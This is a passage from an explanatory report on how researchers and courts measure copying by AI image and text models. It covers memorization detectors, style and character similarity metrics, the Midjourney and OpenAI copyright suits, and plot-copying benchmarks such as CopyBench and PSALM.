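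The right SSCD threshold can differ between image collections. *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025) raised the threshold from 0.6 to 0.85 because all embryo images look alike. When Somepalli and colleagues tested a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, some outputs scored close to 0.65, but the researchers inspected the highest-scoring images and found no copies.

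Nasr and colleagues had the same problem with pixel distance in small models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures. Even with a very strict limit of 0.05, nearly all the supposed copies were plain blue skies or green landscapes. They solved it by comparing each output's distance from its nearest training image with its distances from the next nearest ones. One blue sky was 0.06 from its nearest match, but many other skies were about as close. A real copy was 0.07 from its original and more than 0.2 from almost every other image. This relative test found 1,280 copied images, or 2.5% of the collection.

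The acceptable rate of false alarms also depends on how common copies are. Suppose a detector catches 99% of copies and wrongly flags 1% of new images. If 1.88% of outputs are copies, about two thirds of the flagged images are real copies. If only 0.03% are, the share falls to 3%, and someone would have to check more than 30 flagged images to find each copy. A company might accept that for an automatic filter, since a false alarm only means generating another picture. A photographer who wants to prove infringement needs a much stricter threshold. Nasr and colleagues' grouping method suited that purpose because it could identify 50 copies in 175 million images with no false alarms.

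### Signals from inside the model

All these measures require the original image or a training set to search. Researchers have also looked for signs of memorization in the model's calculations. At each step, Stable Diffusion makes two predictions of the noise to remove, one with the user's prompt and one without it. It then exaggerates the difference between them so that the picture follows the prompt. Yuxin Wen and colleagues showed in 2024 that this difference is unusually large when the prompt triggers a memorized image.

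In *Broken Memories*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead measured how far the unfinished picture moves at each step. They set a normal range from 50 ordinary prompts and flagged any prompt that caused a much larger jump. With a 1% false alarm rate and one image per prompt, this method caught 90% of memorized prompts and Wen's caught 91%. With eight images per prompt, both caught about 99%. A method based on how the model spreads its attention over the prompt's words caught only 62% with one image and 70% with eight.

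These methods are fast and require access to the model but not to the training data. They can show that a prompt probably triggers a memorized image, but not which image it is or who owns it. The test used 500 memorized and 500 ordinary prompts, so copies were far more common than they would be in ordinary use.

*Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* (Kim and Lee, 2026) uses the model's internal signals to locate the copied part of an image. The method finds pixels that the model has almost no freedom to vary. A prompt for "a black background" also fixes many pixels without any copying, so the method subtracts the same measurement taken without a prompt. In the room example, such a method should mark the sofa and walls but not the ship.

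*Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes another sign of memorization. Memorized images strongly activate a few of the network's units, while new images produce more evenly spread activity. A detector based on this pattern doesn't need the prompt.

### Newer image and video models

Much of this research still tests Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022. In November 2026, both *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* and *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* evaluated it on 500 prompts already known to trigger copies. The second also used 219 such prompts for Stable Diffusion 2.0. These prompts are useful for comparing detectors, but they can't be used to measure how often a newer model copies. Di and colleagues found little memorization when they gave the 500 prompts to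 Stable Diffusion 3, but acknowledged that this model may have memorized different images.

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic prompted five models with only the titles of famous works instead of using an old list of prompts, so their results are better evidence about newer models. For paintings, album covers and photographs, average local reuse in recognisable outputs was 28% for Google's Imagen 4, 26% for Stable Diffusion 2, 25% for Stable Diffusion XL, 17% for Stable Diffusion 3 and 11% for Flux Schnell. Imagen 4 was the newest of the five, so copying hasn't simply declined with each generation. The works tested are among the most reproduced images in the world, so the rates for an ordinary photographer's work are probably much lower.

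Video needs a further measure because a clip can copy movement as well as images. *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models* (2024) scores the two separately, comparing frames for content and the changes between frames for motion. The content score is the score of the best-matching frame, so a clip with one copied frame can score as high as a fully copied clip. Nobody seems to have published a count of copies for current commercial video generators, whose training data are private.

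## Measuring copied style and characters in images

Copy detectors such as SSCD compare an output with a particular original, but many artists object to AI images that have no single original. In October 2022, a Reddit user fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 32 pictures by the illustrator Hollie Mengert and posted the model for download. *Elements of Style* (Sobel, 2024) prints some of the model's outputs beside Mengert's pictures. The compositions are clearly different, but the overall look is very similar.

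Researchers have tried to measure similarity in style by training models to recognise style and by comparing whole sets of images. Recognisable characters need a different test, because even one new drawing of Darth Vader may infringe copyright, whatever its style.

### Training a model to recognise style

Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, define style as the overall characteristics that people associate with an artist or movement, such as colour, brushwork and composition. This definition let them use artists' names as labels. They searched the captions of 12 million web images for the names of 5,600 artists, movements and media. They dropped terms with more than 100,000 hits, since words like "photograph" don't identify a style. After removing near-duplicate images and merging the duplicates' labels, they had 511,921 images with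 3,840 different labels.

They then adjusted CLIP so that images with a shared tag got similar embeddings. For each matching pair, training reduces this quantity:

*loss = −log(e^(s/0.1) / sum of e^(s′/0.1))*

Here s is the similarity of the matching pair, and the sum runs over the similarities s′ between one image in that pair and other images in the same batch. The loss falls as the matching pair becomes more similar relative to the other pairs. The researchers call the resulting embeddings contrastive style descriptors.

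A second part of the training uses two altered versions of the same image. Most embedding models learn from versions with changed colours or added blur, which teaches them to ignore the features that make up a style. Somepalli and colleagues used only flips, rotations and changes of size, which preserve the style but also most of the subject. The model learns to ignore subject matter mainly from images of different subjects that share a tag, such as an artist's landscapes and portraits. That can't help much with an artist like Antoine Blanchard, who mostly painted Paris street scenes.

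The test of the descriptors used WikiArt, a collection of about 80,000 works by 1,119 artists. For each of 16,006 works, the model searched the other 64,090 for the closest style. The top match was by the same artist 64.6% of the time, compared with 59.4% for CLIP, 36.0% for SSCD and about 0.09% for random guessing.

Many of the model's errors were between artists of the same movement, such as Monet and Alfred Sisley or Picasso and Georges Braque, so a high score may reflect Impressionism or Cubism more than one painter's style. Thirty untrained people tried a simpler task, choosing which of four images was by the same artist as a fifth, and did worse than every model tested except SSCD. The score may therefore be a poor substitute for the judgment of copyright law's ordinary observer.

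### Which styles Stable Diffusion can imitate

Somepalli and colleagues next searched their tagged images for the closest match to each picture generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1. The table shows how often the top match was tagged with the name of an artist in the prompt.

| Prompt | Style descriptors | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| "A painting in the style of" an artist | 24.5% | 22.3% |
| The same, with a woman as the subject | 10.8% | 7.4% |
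| The same, with a house | 6.4% | 4.5% |
| The same, with a dog | 4.9% | 2.3% |
| Prompts written by real users | 5.7% | 6.1% |

The drop from 24.5% to 4.9% could mean that Stable Diffusion imitates artists less well when they rarely painted dogs, or that the descriptors still rely on subject matter. Retrieval scores alone can't separate these explanations. The descriptors do rely on subject matter less than CLIP does, since they found the right artist about twice as often for dogs.

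Ordinary memorization also contributes to the 24.5%. Every prompt for a painting in Andy Warhol's style produced a version of his *Marilyn Diptych*, and Gustav Klimt's name produced *The Kiss*. Missing artists' names in captions and duplicate tags such as "Van Gogh" and "Vincent van Gogh" lowered the figure by making some correct matches count as errors.

The researchers also gave each of 96 artists a single score by averaging the embeddings of the artist's paintings and measuring how close Stable Diffusion's imitations came to that average. After inspecting the images, they suggested that a score below 0.5 means the style is absent and one above 0.8 strongly indicates that it is present. Georges Seurat scored high. Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy illustrator whose name was popular in prompts, scored low for version 2.1, although version 1.4 could imitate his style.

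They finished this analysis before they came across a report that version 2.1's training data had excluded Rutkowski's work. This is encouraging evidence for the score, because they hadn't chosen the result to fit the report. However, the test detects a style only through the artist's name, so a model that had learned the style without connecting it to the name would also get a low score.

*DiffSim* (2024) measures style with features from an existing diffusion model, without further training. This avoids relying on noisy tags, but checking the measure still requires someone to decide which pictures share a style.

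### Comparing sets instead of pairs

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, argue that comparing pairs of images is the wrong approach for a generator, which can produce any number of them. One close match may be luck, and an average distance means little unless we know how much it varies by chance. They test whether two sets of works come from the same distribution, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

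*MMD² = average similarity within set A + average similarity within set B − 2 × average similarity between A and B*

They calculate similarity from CLIP embeddings on a scale from 0 to 1. If the average similarity is 0.6 both within each set and between the sets, MMD² is zero. If the average between the sets falls to 0.4, MMD² is 0.4. To check whether chance could explain a result, they pool the images, randomly split them into two new sets and recalculate MMD², repeating this 500 times. They call the original sets distinct if fewer than 1% of the random splits give an MMD² at least as high.

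The test was applied to 7,500 images in ten art styles. A third were made by people, a third by Stable Diffusion and a third by an older model, Latent Diffusion. The test distinguished the human works from each model's images in every style, and found no difference between two samples from the same source. Six to ten images from each source were usually enough to tell the sources apart.

People do much worse with single images. In an earlier study of the same collection, they told AI art from human art with about 58% accuracy. Mukherjee and Chang call this contrast a "perceptual paradox", but part of it comes from comparing sets of images with single images. Suppose someone with 58% accuracy saw 101 images from one source and chose the source they guessed most often. If the errors were independent, they would be right about 95% of the time. The test needs far fewer images, so CLIP detects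 differences that people miss.

Those differences are not necessarily artistic, since some of Latent Diffusion's pictures contained stray lettering such as "Renaissance Art Style". A similar doubt applies to the results for newer models. This table compares their images with human art in all ten styles, and with 200 of Monet's water lily paintings.

| Model | MMD² from human art | MMD² from Monet |
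|---|---|---|
| Latent Diffusion (2021) | 0.078 | 0.181 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 (2022) | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Stable Diffusion XL (2023) | 0.126 | 0.396 |
| FLUX (2024) | 0.167 | 0.545 |
| FLUX-Krea (2025) | 0.169 | 0.501 |

Mukherjee and Chang take the rising scores as evidence that better models don't simply copy more. But they observe that Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX tend to produce images that resemble photographs or 3D renders. If a model is asked for a Monet and returns something like a photograph of a pond, the image is further from Monet's work because the model failed at the task.

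The scores also depend on the analysis. The average distance between human art and Stable Diffusion's images in the same style was 0.837 in one analysis and 0.235 in another. The larger figure is close to the distance the researchers found between Art Nouveau and Japanese ukiyo-e prints, but that comparison would be a poor basis for a legal argument.

### Distinct sets can still contain copies

Mukherjee and Chang reason that if a model merely resampled its training data, its images would be indistinguishable from human art, but this holds only if the model copies evenly. A model that had memorized 50 paintings out of thousands and produced nothing else would also produce a set of images distinguishable from human art. The earlier searches of Stable Diffusion found that memorization is uneven, with heavily duplicated images memorized far more often than others.

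In one robustness check, they added random noise to 200 paintings in each of three styles and compared the noisy copies with the originals. When the noise was at least half as strong as the picture's own variation, the test found a difference between the two sets in all three styles, even though every copy kept its original composition.

A model that copies only occasionally is even harder to catch this way. Suppose a share ε of its outputs are copies drawn at random from the human works, and the rest are new. Then:

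*MMD² for all outputs = (1 − ε)² × MMD² for the new outputs*

If one output in ten is a copy, the score is still 81% of what it would be with no copies.

Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge that the test can miss rare copies, so they also checked individual images. For each of 2,500 images per model, they found the nearest match among 2,500 human works, using CLIP, SSIM and LPIPS. They flagged any match closer than 99% of the nearest matches between human works in the same style. The check flagged none of Stable Diffusion's images and seven of Latent Diffusion's. On inspection, all seven showed different subjects from the paintings they had matched.

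The check was very unlikely to find copies, because Stable Diffusion trained on more than two billion images and the researchers compared its output with only 2,500. Their baseline of about 25 false alarms per model if nothing was memorized is also doubtful. It assumes that new AI images resemble human paintings as closely as human paintings resemble each other, and their main result contradicts this.

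Even a perfect test of distinctiveness wouldn't establish originality in US copyright law. The Supreme Court requires independent creation and a small amount of creativity, so two Impressionists who paint similar rivers without copying each other can both produce original works. US courts also refuse copyright to images made entirely by AI, however unusual, because the law requires a human author.

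### The legal dispute over style

The common view is that copyright doesn't protect style, so an image that copies only an artist's style can't infringe. Courts have often ruled this way. In 2020, a federal court in Michigan rejected a plaintiff's claim to own a copyright in the anime style. The rule makes practical sense because exclusive rights in loose brushwork and outdoor light would have let the first Impressionist stop the others from painting that way.

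Sobel replies that the slogan "you can't copyright style" conflates very different things. Anime is a genre that anyone may use, but "style" can also mean a particular combination of choices about line, colour, shape and arrangement. The combination may be protectable even when no single choice is. Sobel adds that courts regularly find protected expression across a group of works, so an artist needn't always point to a single picture. Sobel is arguing about what the law already is, and accepts that there are powerful reasons to narrow it.

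On the common view, a useful measure would have to ignore style and detect only what remains, such as a copied arrangement of figures. A high style score would prove nothing about infringement, though it might help to show that AI images compete with the artist's work. (Experiments on imitating authors' prose come up later, with the evidence on market harm.)

Under Sobel's view, a measure would have to identify the choices that recur in an artist's work, establish how unusual their combination is, and show that the output copied that combination. A style descriptor reduces all this to one number, and each artist's score compares the output with an average of the artist's pictures, which may not resemble any of them.

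Similarity scores would be easier to interpret with a baseline from artists who had never seen the work being imitated. Suppose the imitations of Mengert's work scored 0.85 against her illustrations. That would be little evidence of copying if other illustrators in her field who had never seen her work typically scored 0.80, but much stronger evidence if they typically scored 0.40.

The distributional test could in principle compare a model's outputs with one artist's catalogue, as Mukherjee and Chang suggest. But it distinguished every model's water lilies from Monet's, even though the prompt specified his style. A defendant could use such a result to argue that almost any imitation is distinct.

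US courts are unlikely to settle the question soon. In the visual artists' class action against Stability AI, Midjourney and two other companies, the judge has moved the summary judgment hearing to 29 September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026).

### Characters that the prompt doesn't name

A new picture of a character, like the earlier images of Darth Vader in Telford, may infringe copyright without copying any training image. In 2015, the federal appeals court for the western states held that copyright protects the Batmobile as a character. The court asked whether a character has consistent, recognisable traits and is especially distinctive.

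Image models can draw a character the user hasn't named. A request for a yellow cartoon boy with spiky hair and a skateboard may produce Bart Simpson, because so many of the training pictures that fit the description show him. A benchmark should therefore use prompts with names to measure which characters the model can draw, and separate prompts with only descriptions to estimate how often people might get a protected character by accident.

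A person or an image-recognition model then has to decide which character, if any, each image shows. A model can do this quickly, but it may label any man in a black helmet as Darth Vader. Human judges make similar mistakes if they know which character the researchers are looking for. A fair test would mix the outputs with pictures of generic heroes and villains, and let the judges answer that an image shows no specific character.

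The measured rate also depends on whether the denominator is images or characters. For example, a test might use descriptions of 50 characters, without naming them, and generate 20 images for each. If 30 images show the intended character, that is 3% of the images, but if those 30 are spread over 15 characters, the model has produced 30% of the characters. These rates help estimate the risk to users, but a studio needs only one clear image to prove infringement.

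### The studios' suits against Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed in September. Disney and Universal say that Midjourney's models can generate characters such as Bart Simpson and Darth Vader, as Syzov (2026) reports in *Midjourney*. Midjourney argues that training on pictures of protected characters is fair use.

One dispute in the case is about how the studios obtained their examples. Midjourney wants them to hand over every prompt and resulting image, including those from attempts that produced nothing infringing. OpenAI made a similar request of the *New York Times*. In the Midjourney case, a full record would show how often attempts failed and whether the prompts named the characters, but the failures wouldn't make a successful picture of Darth Vader any less recognisable.

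Midjourney has also demanded details of the studios' own use of AI, as Grant (2026) describes in *Midjourney strikes back*. A judge had limited disclosure to uses that led to images and videos for consumers. Midjourney wants it to cover internal uses such as storyboards, because it thinks they would show that training on unlicensed material is normal in the industry. The studios' lead lawyer called its requests a fishing expedition.

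The studios will get much better evidence about training. On 29 September 2026, a magistrate judge approved an agreement that requires Midjourney to copy all the image and video training data for versions 4 to 8 of its image model, and for its video model, to storage that the studios' lawyers and experts control. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026) adds that the data must include captions. The experts could count how many training pictures show each character, check which captions accompany them, and search for film frames that match an output.

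In July 2026, Midjourney asked the court to reject the claim that it is liable for contributing to its users' infringement, citing a March Supreme Court ruling that limited such liability for internet providers. The studios answer that the ruling still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. Prompts could matter to this argument because a user who types "Darth Vader" has chosen the character, while one who asks for a villain in black armour may not have. The motion was still pending in mid-October 2026.

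## Copying a novel's plot without copying its words

A new story can infringe copyright even if none of it is an exact copy, just as a new drawing of Darth Vader can. In *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930), a US appeals court explained that if copyright covered only the exact text, plagiarists could escape by making trivial changes. The playwright who had sued still lost. Her play and the defendant's film were both about a marriage between the children of feuding Jewish and Irish families, which the court treated as an idea anyone could use. A plot becomes protectable somewhere between the bare idea and the full text, but the court said "nobody ever can" fix that boundary.

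Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *COPYBENCH*, quote this ruling to explain why they tried to count copied plots as well as copied words. (A different Chen led the work on combining image measures.)

### How CopyBench counts events and characters

CopyBench's test for copied words resembles the extraction tests described earlier. The researchers give a model 200 words from one of 16 popular novels and compare its continuation with the novel's next 50 words. A ROUGE-L score above 0.8 counts as copying.

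The test for copied plots uses 118 novels that have a CliffsNotes study guide, and it works in four steps:

1. GPT-4 reads the guide's summary and lists about twenty main events and the names of the characters.
2. The model being tested receives a story opening based on one of the first five events, with a request for an original story of about 500 words. Two of the three versions of the request also tell it to keep the story distinct from existing copyrighted novels.
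3. A smaller language model, Flan-T5-XL, reads the story in pieces of 128 tokens and decides whether any piece supports the statement that a listed event happened.
4. A program searches the story for the characters' names, ignoring any that were in the opening.

A story counts as copying events if it has more than five matches, and as copying characters if it has more than three.

In one published example, a Llama 2 model continued a story in a way that anyone who knows *To Kill a Mockingbird* would recognise, yet the story passed both tests under these rules. The opening said that Atticus Finch had to defend Tom Robinson. The model added a hostile town, a guilty verdict despite a strong defence, and Tom's death while trying to escape from prison. The story scored only four events and no characters, and one of those events, Atticus agreeing to defend Tom, was already in the opening.

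To check the automatic matching, human annotators read 82 stories and marked which events and characters appeared. The matching had an F1 score, which combines missed and false matches, of 0.94 for characters and 0.76 for events. Flan-T5 found 87% of the events that people found, but people confirmed only 68% of the matches it reported, so it counted about 28% more events than they did (87/68 ≈ 1.28). The researchers had chosen stories from across the range of scores. A random sample would have had fewer stories with many real matches, so the share of false matches would probably have been higher.

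The matching could also miss deliberate plagiarism, because the listed events contain names, such as "Boo Radley saves Jem and Scout from Bob Ewell." A story that kept the rescue but renamed all four characters wouldn't strictly support that statement.

### Blocking copied sentences doesn't block copied plots

The table gives the share of outputs that exceeded each threshold.

| Model | Words | Events | Characters |
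|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3 70B with phrase blocking | 0.6% | 7.2% | 15.5% |
| Llama 3 70B with chatbot training | 0.2% | 1.2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.4% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

All three kinds of copying rose between the smaller and larger Llama models. The paper's abstract gives 5.9% instead of 6.9% for the larger model's non-literal copying. The columns don't show which kind is more common, because the tests use different books, prompts and thresholds.

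The third row is the most useful for anyone designing a safeguard. Phrase blocking keeps the model from generating any token that would complete a sequence of words from the books. It nearly eliminated copied passages but had almost no effect on copied plots. Telling Llama 3 70B not to copy protected works made little difference to either.

Chatbot training reduced all three rates for Llama 3 70B, but it didn't always reduce plot copying. In Mixtral 8x7B, a model from the French company Mistral, the rate of copied passages fell from 1.0% to 0.1% after this training, while the rate of copied events rose from 1.3% to 2.0%. GPT-4 Turbo copied fewer passages than GPT-3.5 Turbo but more events and characters. A developer who measured only matching words would have recorded an improvement in both cases.

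CopyBench has no control group of stories by writers who hadn't read the novels. Llama 2 7B is a rough substitute. Only 0.2% of its stories exceeded the event threshold, which suggests that coincidence alone rarely produces that many matches. But a more capable model might match more events without copying, because it may develop an opening more logically. A story that begins with a lawyer defending an accused man, for example, will probably include a trial.

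These models all date from 2024 or earlier. *ISACL* (2025), which looks for leaks of copyrighted text in a model's internal state, reused CopyBench's request for an original story. But nobody seems to have published CopyBench scores for the leading commercial models of 2026, so the rise from 8B to 70B doesn't show how often a current chatbot copies a plot.

### Removing stock elements before comparing

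CopyBench counts every listed event equally, but US courts often try to remove the unprotected parts of a work before comparing it with another. *Not All Similarities Are Created Equal* (Hacohen, Haviv and colleagues, 2024) describes the method set out in *Computer Associates v. Altai*, a 1992 case about software. The court describes the work at several levels of generality, filters out what copyright doesn't protect, and compares the rest with the accused work. It filters out ideas, facts and stock elements (*scènes à faire*). It can also filter out clichés, and one court let a defendant copy "You've Got to Stand for Something" from a song because the phrase was already so common.

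Suppose a crime novel has the ten events below, and a model writes two stories that each share some of them.

| Event in the novel | Stock? | Story A | Story B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detective returns to her home town for a funeral | Yes | Shared | – |
| The police chief resents her | Yes | Shared | – |
| The church bell rings once before each body turns up | No | Shared | Shared |
| Every victim has drowned on dry land | No | – | Shared |
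| An old friend lies to her | Yes | Shared | – |
| The chief takes her off the case | Yes | Shared | – |
| The bell-ringer is deaf and takes his cue from a lamp | No | – | Shared |
| She breaks into a suspect's house | Yes | – | – |
| She confronts the killer during a storm | Yes | Shared | – |
| She puts out the lamp and keeps the secret | No | – | Shared |

Story A shares six of the ten events and Story B shares four, so a threshold of five shared events flags only Story A. Removing the six stock events leaves four, of which Story A shares one (25%) and Story B shares all four.

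The result depends on the wording of the list. If the third event becomes "the killer gives a warning before each murder", it is a stock element too, and Story A's score falls to zero. A version detailed enough to include the time and the name of the church might match neither story.

Filtering out stock events one at a time can also remove too much, because an original combination of them may be protectable. A third story might contain all six stock events in the same unusual order and still score zero after filtering.

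### Asking a model what is generic

Judges usually rely on their own sense of a genre to decide which events are stock. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren (2024), in *Copyright Regenerated*, propose using generative models to measure this. A model most readily produces patterns that were common in its training data, so how easily it produces an element could indicate how generic that element is. Courts would give generic elements less protection. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren intend the score as evidence for a judge to weigh, and they reject any automatic test for infringement.

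Their own experiment used images and a technique called textual inversion, which searches for an invented word, represented inside the model as a list of numbers, that makes Stable Diffusion reproduce a chosen picture. The more such words it takes to reproduce a picture, the more original the picture is supposed to be. One word was enough for a portrait of Barack Obama and for Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, but not for less common pictures.

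Hacohen and colleagues also tried the idea on English idioms with GPT-2. The model assigned "mouth" a probability of 74% after "put words in someone's", but after "play it by" it assigned a higher probability to "yourself" than to "ear". "Play it by ear" is at least as much of a cliché, so a low probability can reflect a gap in what the model has learned about English rather than an original phrase.

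Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes in AI*, developed a similar measure for plots, though their purpose was to study how repetitive AI stories are. They cut a story off at successive points, have a model write 20 new continuations from each, and ask GPT-4 whether a later plot element from the original story appears in them. If it appears in a share p of the continuations from one point, it scores:

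*uniqueness = −log(p)*

The final score is an average of these values across the cut-off points, weighted toward the early ones, because an element the model produces from very little context is more predictable.

Suppose the confrontation in a storm in the invented crime novel appears in 16 of 20 continuations and the bell appears in one. With natural logarithms, the storm scores 0.22 and the bell scores 3.0, so sharing the bell counts for about thirteen times as much as sharing the storm. Weighting events this way avoids having to label each one as stock or original.

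#### Why the measure fails for famous books

If the novel becomes a bestseller and the model memorizes it, the bell might appear in 18 of 20 continuations. Its score would then fall to 0.11, half that of the storm, and the author's most distinctive invention would look like the most generic part of the plot.

*The Starry Night* already has this problem. Stable Diffusion can easily reproduce it because the internet contains many copies of that one painting, not because many painters independently arrived at the same composition. By the same logic, *Harry Potter* would get less protection than an obscure novel because Llama 3.1 70B memorized nearly all of it.

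Hacohen and Elkin-Koren argue that critics are wrong to treat memorization as a sign of infringement, because models tend to memorize what is generic if their training data reflect real-world use. They also think a work can lose some protection as its expression becomes widespread, though a complex one may stay protected against word-for-word copying. Hacohen and colleagues suggest that developers may need to remove duplicates and pirated material before using a model this way. Removing duplicates would help, but in the earlier deletion experiments, filters missed many slightly altered copies. A plot also spreads through reviews, study guides and fan fiction that copy none of the novel's sentences. Xu and colleagues saw no effect of memorization on the stories they tested, but they expect their score to work only for texts outside the training data as models memorize more.

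A better approach would be to use a model trained without the novel or anything derived from it. Even then, what is common in AI stories may not be common in literature. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the beginning of a Kafka story in which a man asks a policeman for directions. In Kafka's ending, the policeman tells him to give up. None of GPT-4's 100 continuations resembled that ending, but 50 included directions to take the second left and 16 mentioned a bakery. The bakery recurs in GPT-4's continuations, but that doesn't make it a stock element of fiction.

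Models other than GPT-4 also show this repetition. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) compared stories from ten models and from people by asking which of two candidates was more similar to a reference story. Self-similarity was between 80% and 90% for most models, compared with 30.8% for human writers. So when two AI stories have the same plot, shared tendencies may explain it better than copying from a particular novel.

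### Summaries of novels and summaries of news

Recent rulings in New York show how the type of work affects what a summary may take from it. In the combined cases against OpenAI, Judge Sidney Stein had earlier found that ChatGPT's summaries of news articles were not substantially similar to the originals. Loeb & Loeb's *In Re OpenAI Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* explains that the summaries took only elements that copyright doesn't protect, and differed from the articles in style, tone, length and sentence structure.

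In October 2025, Stein reached a different conclusion about ChatGPT's detailed summary of George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones* and its outline for an alternative sequel. OpenAI compared them to the news summaries and asked Stein to dismiss the claim. He refused because a reasonable jury could find both outputs substantially similar to Martin's work. He applied the "more discerning observer" test, which courts use for works that mix protected and unprotected elements. Under this test, the observer sets the unprotected elements aside before comparing the works.

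Copyright doesn't protect facts, so a summary of a report on a flood may contain little protected material if it uses its own wording. The events in *A Game of Thrones* are George R. R. Martin's inventions, so a detailed summary can contain a great deal of protected material without quoting a sentence. A word-matching test would not detect this difference because it would give both summaries low scores.

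Stein's reasoning doesn't give programmers a precise formula, though. He wrote that the summary conveyed the novel's "overall tone and feel" by repeating its plot, characters and themes. Anyone is free to use a theme such as the struggle for a throne, but Stein didn't say how much each element contributed. He decided only that the claim could go ahead and expressed no view on whether the outputs were fair use.

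Calling an output a news summary isn't a complete defence either. Fourteen news and magazine publishers sued the Canadian company Cohere over its Command models, partly for producing what they call "substitutive summaries". Cohere replied that Command put "abstracted facts into new and original sentences" (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Reflections on Judge McMahon's denial of partial motion to dismiss*, 2025). On 13 November 2025, Judge Colleen McMahon let the claim proceed. Some outputs allegedly copied entire paragraphs word for word (Miller Johnson, 2025). McMahon accepted that nobody owns the facts in an article, but noted that a compilation of facts may be original enough to protect (Loeb & Loeb, *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc*, 2025).

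The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup reports that McMahon also declined to treat any fixed percentage of copied text as decisive. The importance of the part taken also matters, and a small part can infringe if it is the "heart" of the work. This is a problem for every threshold in CopyBench. In the invented crime novel, the deaf bell-ringer is only one of ten events, but it is the solution to the mystery.

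### Can a language model judge similarity?

Newer measures ask a language model to make this kind of qualitative judgment. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (Scharrenberg and Sun, 2026) describes the most detailed one, PSALM, which is based on EU copyright law. Six of its evaluators measure similarity in writing style, narrative voice, characters, plot, scenes and the fictional world. Four more assess parody, pastiche, quotation and stock elements. For plot, the judge model GPT-5-nano compares the two texts on six points, including the sequence of events and the turning points, then chooses one of five verdicts, worth 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 or 1. Its instructions give the sequence of events more weight than generic plot functions, but Scharrenberg and Sun chose the weights by judgment.

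PSALM scores stock elements separately but doesn't remove them before comparing plots. Two stories could therefore score 0.8 for plot and 0.5 for stock elements whether the parts they share are stock or original, which was the difference between Story A and Story B.

Scharrenberg and Sun fine-tuned a small Llama model on translated passages from old Dutch literature. For the English passages that they later tried to make it forget, the average score for plot, characters, scenes and world rose from 0.21 to 0.99. They conclude that the model had learned more than the exact words. However, the average for word-matching measures also rose, from 0.05 to 1.00, so the model was mostly reciting the text, which reproduces the plot as well.

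Scharrenberg and Sun then used a training method intended to make the model forget those passages, and exact copies disappeared. The scores for plot and the other content measures fell to between about 0.15 and 0.35, compared with averages before fine-tuning of 0.21 in English and 0.04 in Dutch. The model may still have remembered some of the plots, especially in Dutch, but the prompts alone could explain some of the remaining similarity. The original model received only general scenarios, while the later versions received questions that mentioned characters, settings or events from the passages.

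#### The wording of the question

A judge model's answer depends on how general the question is. Xu and colleagues told GPT-4 to disregard names, specific objects and exact dates when it compared plots, but noted that a different prompt could make it look for smaller details. In the Kafka example, most of the continuations would match if the question were whether the policeman gives directions, and half would match if it were whether he says to take the second left. Both questions are reasonable, but a plaintiff would prefer the first and a defendant the second. Both sides should have to use a prompt chosen before anyone has seen the scores.

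An overall percentage does not show this choice. *Rethinking Literary Plagiarism in LLMs through the Lens of Copyright Laws* (Tan, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports 78.72% similarity between famous books and related text obtained with carefully designed prompts. That figure means little without a baseline for how similar independently written novels in the same genre are to each other.

#### Judges that already know the book

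A judge model has probably been trained on the same famous novels as the model it is judging. If a story mentions Atticus Finch and a trial, the judge may credit the story with events from *To Kill a Mockingbird* that it leaves out. CopyBench's human check found many false event matches but didn't establish their cause. To test for this kind of error, researchers could change the names in both texts and run the comparison again. If the plot score fell sharply, the judge had been relying on the names or on its memory of the book.

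#### No agreed right answer

Judge models can still be better than the alternatives at recognising a reworded event. Four people compared 20 pairs of plot segments, and their average answers had a correlation of 0.85 with GPT-4's, 0.50 with embeddings and 0.33 with a measure of shared word sequences. The four people agreed only moderately with each other, scoring 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

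People who agree that two segments share an event may still disagree about infringement. Chen and colleagues asked their annotators only whether events and characters appeared, and warn against drawing legal conclusions from the results. Scharrenberg and Sun tested PSALM on 50 pairs of texts written to represent particular scores. All ten evaluators did well, though those for character similarity and pastiche were the least accurate. But the test shows only that GPT-5-nano can recognise the categories the test's designers had in mind. Scharrenberg and Sun acknowledge that legal experts still need to check how the scores relate to infringement.

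*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025), the paper behind the "clean room" standard, suggests that a precise definition of substantial similarity may be impossible. Court rulings are the closest available substitute for correct answers. Researchers could give a judge model the works from old copyright cases, with names changed and the rulings withheld, and measure how often it agrees with the court. They would need obscure cases, because a model trained on text about a famous case such as *Nichols* could reproduce the ruling from its training data instead of comparing the works.

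## Whether AI output replaces the original in the market

An output can replace an original in the market without resembling it, while even an exact copy may take away few customers. The Third Circuit, a US appeals court, ruled on a case of each kind in 2026.

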